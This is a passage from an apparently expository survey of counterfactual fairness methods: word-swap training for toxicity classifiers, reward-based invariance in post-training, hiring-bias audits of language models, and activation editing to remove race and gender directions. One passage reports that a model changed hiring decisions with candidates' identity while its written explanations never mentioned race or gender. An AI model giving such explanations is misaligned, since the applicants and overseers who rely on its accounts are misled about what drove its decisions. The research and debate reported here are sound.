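| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, $\lambda=0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, $\lambda=1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, $\lambda=5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

The first two columns of numbers show the average gap between swapped versions of short non-toxic comments. Strong pairing almost eliminated this gap for the 35 trained words but reduced it by only a sixth for the new ones, so most of what the classifier learned was specific to the trained words.

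Blindness can give a classifier a perfect score that nobody should want. The blind classifier gave "Some people are gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" the same toxicity score of 0.61, so a moderator who removes everything above 0.5 would delete all four sentences. "Christian" was one of the held-out words, which were not hidden from the classifier, and that sentence scored 0.16. The difference between the Muslim and Christian sentences was 0.45, slightly larger than before training.

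The last column covers toxic comments. For each identity word, Garg and colleagues calculated the share of toxic comments containing it that the classifier caught, then averaged the differences between words. Strong pairing increased this average gap from 0.082 to 0.112, although it halved the corresponding gap for non-toxic comments. A forum that used strong pairing would wrongly remove fewer harmless comments about some groups, but it would protect groups less evenly from abuse.

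Overall accuracy hardly changed. All the classifiers had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, where AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. But Garg and colleagues measured AUC on a set of comments with fewer identity words than the set they used for fairness, so a loss confined to comments about identity would barely affect it. Among toxic comments with identity words, they found 83 that the original classifier caught and the strongly paired one missed, and only 20 that the strongly paired one caught and the original missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, like "That's so gay", where the identity word is itself the insult. The other 56 misses are harder to justify, because those comments would presumably still have been toxic after a swap.

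### Why the exceptions disappeared

Even when Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, to protect asymmetric cases, the model's scores for toxic pairs became nearly equal. The average gap on toxic comments fell to 0.029.

This happens because the classifier stores one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word and uses it wherever the word occurs. The easiest way to make "gay" and "straight" interchangeable in harmless sentences is to give them nearly the same embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Between identity words, it averaged 0.25 in the original classifier and 0.81 after strong pairing on non-toxic comments alone. Once the embeddings are that close, the classifier can hardly distinguish the words in an insult either, so it has no easy way to represent the exception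 for toxic comments that the developer wrote into the training data.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried to improve coverage with a longer, automatically built word list. They paired each comment with both a swapped copy and a blinded one. The average gap fell from 0.0084 to 0.0008, and overall accuracy rose from 91.7 to 92.5 percent. But accuracy on toxic comments fell from 82.7 to 73.3 percent, a drop that isn't visible in the overall figure because most comments are harmless. They also measured the gap with the same list they had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether a longer list helps with words still missing from it.

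Mistakes in the swaps do more damage in training than in testing. Lohia retrains the classifier on altered texts that keep their original labels, so a swap that also replaces "polite" with "rude" trains it to score polite and rude text the same.

### Training models that write

Augmentation is easy to apply to language models. The software guide *FairLangProc* (2025) distinguishes a one-sided version, which replaces each sentence with its swapped copy, from a two-sided version, which keeps both. A model that trains on "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" equally often should be less likely to favor one pronoun. In post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to respond to requests, a developer can also supply the same target answer for both versions of a prompt. Kondapally and colleagues did this for dialect, using a model's own scores for the Standard English tweets as the targets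 for both versions. This raises the scores of the disfavored dialect, whereas a model could satisfy a penalty on the difference alone by lowering the Standard English scores.

The swap rule is harder to apply to open-ended answers, since two good answers can use different words. Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta worked on this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in "Black" and "White" or in words for women and men. A language model followed a policy that the team had written with domain experts, and labeled 1,737 pairs as needing equivalent answers, 379 as needing different ones, and 466 as allowing either. For example, requests for cooking instructions need equivalent answers, while a request for notable female filmmakers needs a different answer from the same request about men.

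They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen answers, a reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. This ordinary procedure made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups, even though every training prompt called for equivalent answers.

The reward model was partly responsible. It scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. That bonus is harmless in itself, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored an answer higher with the prompt it was written for than with the swapped prompt, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This does affect the comparison, and it teaches the model to tailor its answers to the group.

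Demir and colleagues tested four remedies. The most literal one penalizes differences in next-token probabilities, much as Garg's pairing does for scores. It kept those probabilities very close, but small differences added up over a long answer. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model described general management tasks and added that gender doesn't matter. For a female executive, it described an empathetic champion of gender inclusion who listens well.

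Their best method compares rewards instead of words. Let $y$ be an answer to prompt $x$ and $y'$ an answer to the swapped prompt $x'$, and let $\tau$ exchange the identity words in an answer. With $r$ as the reward, the method adds a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2.$$

The method rewrites the answers about a man to be about a woman, then checks whether they score as well under the woman's prompt as the answers originally written for that prompt. Any general preference for one prompt cancels out.

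This penalty allows harmless rewording but also some harmful differences. If a model suggests teaching projects to women who ask about "ECE" but engineering projects to men who ask the same thing, and the reward model scores both answers equally, the penalty is zero. The evaluation has a related weakness, because the three language models that judged the answers each saw only one answer at a time and had to predict how the model would have answered the other version.

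All four remedies slowed the growth of differences between groups, but none stopped it. The best one handled exceptions better than Garg's classifier had. When Demir and colleagues applied it only to the pairs that called for equivalent answers, and trained on the other pairs in the ordinary way, the model kept using identity where it was relevant. But the model correctly answered fewer of the multiple-choice questions that call for a distinction between groups, and its gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions ended as large as under ordinary training.

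In a larger comparison, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) also link post-training to identity effects. They examined simulated hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Post-trained models selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold and the disability penalty about two and a half times.

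"Amplifies" makes this sound worse than it is. Before post-training, qualifications had almost no effect on the models' decisions, so identity had little to influence. Post-training also increased the effect of qualifications, by a factor of about 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only a little weight and disability lost some. Still, post-training did not remove the effect of identity, and it left disabled people behind. In the one model family whose training data were public, the safety examples advocated equality for disabled people less often than for women or racial minorities.

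### Bias that returns with context

A model can also pass a swap test in one setting and fail in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompts had little other context, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open models.

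The researchers then added details that an employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description.

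Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signs of identity in them changed, but none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender.

Two papers from 2026 partly confirm these findings. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models favored women in a Japanese corporate setting, even when told to disregard names and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found 22 gender biases and 21 racial or ethnic biases across six models, and all of these biases favored women or minorities.

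The newest models may have less of this bias. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 model favored White names, its 2024 model favored Black names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no reliable gap. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) detected no significant effect of identity cues on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to job candidates. But rerunning the same résumés changed the shortlists at least as much as changing the candidates' identity did, so this noise could mask an effect.

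### Editing what the model represents

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal computation. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so moving the activations along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Their method, *affine concept editing*, has four steps.

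1. Run the model on synthetic prompts about people with typically White and typically Black names, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a race direction, $u$.
3. Find where each group's average falls along $u$, and take the midpoint, $b$.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint along $u$ and leave it otherwise unchanged:

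$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u.$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the race direction. Suppose the average position is 3 for White names and −1 for Black names, so the midpoint is 1. If Greg Baker's file is at 2.6 and Jamal Jones's is at −0.8, the edit moves both to 1. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer and token.

The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in the contexts where instructions had failed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percent.

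Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous résumés, adding a line that said the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the models greatly reduced this preference, even though the edit came from prompts that signaled race through names. Garg's word list could not have produced this reduction. The result suggests that these models represent a Black-sounding name and a Howard affiliation partly in the same way.

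The earlier results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) are less encouraging. Nguyen and Tan searched two small models for a set of directions that represented race. They copied parts of the activations from one applicant's file to another's, looking for a part that changed the decision as swapping the names would have. For Gemma 2B, the best part had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. Replacing its contents with an average over all races cut their measure of bias by 58 percent in college admissions and 38 percent in hiring.

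The edit Nguyen and Tan learned from admissions also worked in hiring, but not when the prompt described the same applicants in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. In that case, measured bias fell only because the model's acceptance rate dropped from 41 to under 4 percent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did hardly better than averaging the layer's entire contents. Karvonen and Marks's results generalized better, which might be because they edited every layer and token rather than one layer at the last token, or because they used larger models. For now, a developer should test the edit again whenever the prompt changes.

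A model can also represent race strongly in its activations while treating racial groups almost equally in its outputs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White names and 27.13 percent with Black names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. The researchers then computed the average difference in activations between the two groups, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activations for approved applicants with White names. At the highest strength, adding it in certain middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approvals tested into denials. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect.

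Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment shows that Gemma still has information about race that can affect a decision if something amplifies it. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that a page about company culture might be enough to do so. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a hidden bias, which is too strong, because no ordinary name shifts the activations by 40 times the average difference. The effect was also inconsistent. Pushing Black-named approvals the other way did little in Gemma, Qwen2.5 had the opposite pattern, and Llama 3.1 gave no reliable result.

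### From listed words to group membership

If a model is insensitive to a list of words, swapping those words does not change its output. Removing its reliance on group membership is a much larger task, because the model must also stop using a university, a dialect or anything else as a sign of the group. Garg's blind classifier was perfectly insensitive to the listed words, but that gives no reason to expect that it stopped relying on group membership. A developer can check for that only by testing cues not used in training.

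Internal editing has a better chance of passing such tests, but the evidence is mixed. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found that models that seemed unbiased when a question named a group still relied on stereotypes when it only hinted at one. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that editing the neurons for indirect racial cues changed behavior less than editing those for direct ones, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. To reduce bias against African American English, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* extracted a separate direction from examples of the dialect. A direction based on names might have worked there too, but we can't assume it would work for Jones's cover note.

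*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that removing more of the activations to be safe often takes away a large part of what the model represents and makes the rest less useful. Even then, erasing a concept doesn't guarantee that all the information is gone or that the result is fair, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

With editing, unlike word swaps, nobody has to write the file that Jones would have submitted as a White man or find every word in his real file that hints at his race. But someone still has to sort examples into groups, and the earlier objections apply to that sorting. Karvonen and Marks sorted theirs by name, so Greg Baker of Howard would count as White. Sorting by university would count him as Black and might produce a different direction. Rubin's objection also applies. He complained that "had he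 been White" describes many different changes, and here each way of choosing the examples gives "race" a different meaning inside the model.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies too. If attending Howard is part of what race consists of, a thorough edit will remove some of what the model knows about the university, while a narrow one will leave some of race in place. The edit also enforces a moral view. The employer who saw more ability in Jones's twelve months of work than in Baker's would want the model to keep that distinction, but moving both files to the same point would probably weaken it. The edit also moves an applicant with a Korean name to the midpoint between Black and White, which means little for that applicant. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they covered only two races and two genders.

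Exceptions are no easier to handle than they were for Garg. An edit made at every token applies whether or not identity matters to the question, so the developer has to decide when to switch it on. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that suppressing a model's response to signs of age could remove both stereotypes and the adjustments that protect children. An employer could use the race edit for screening applications and leave it out of a chatbot that explains discrimination law. Disability would be harder because, even within hiring, the employer may want the model to ignore a disability when judging an applicant's skills but consider it when the applicant asks for a screen reader at the interview.
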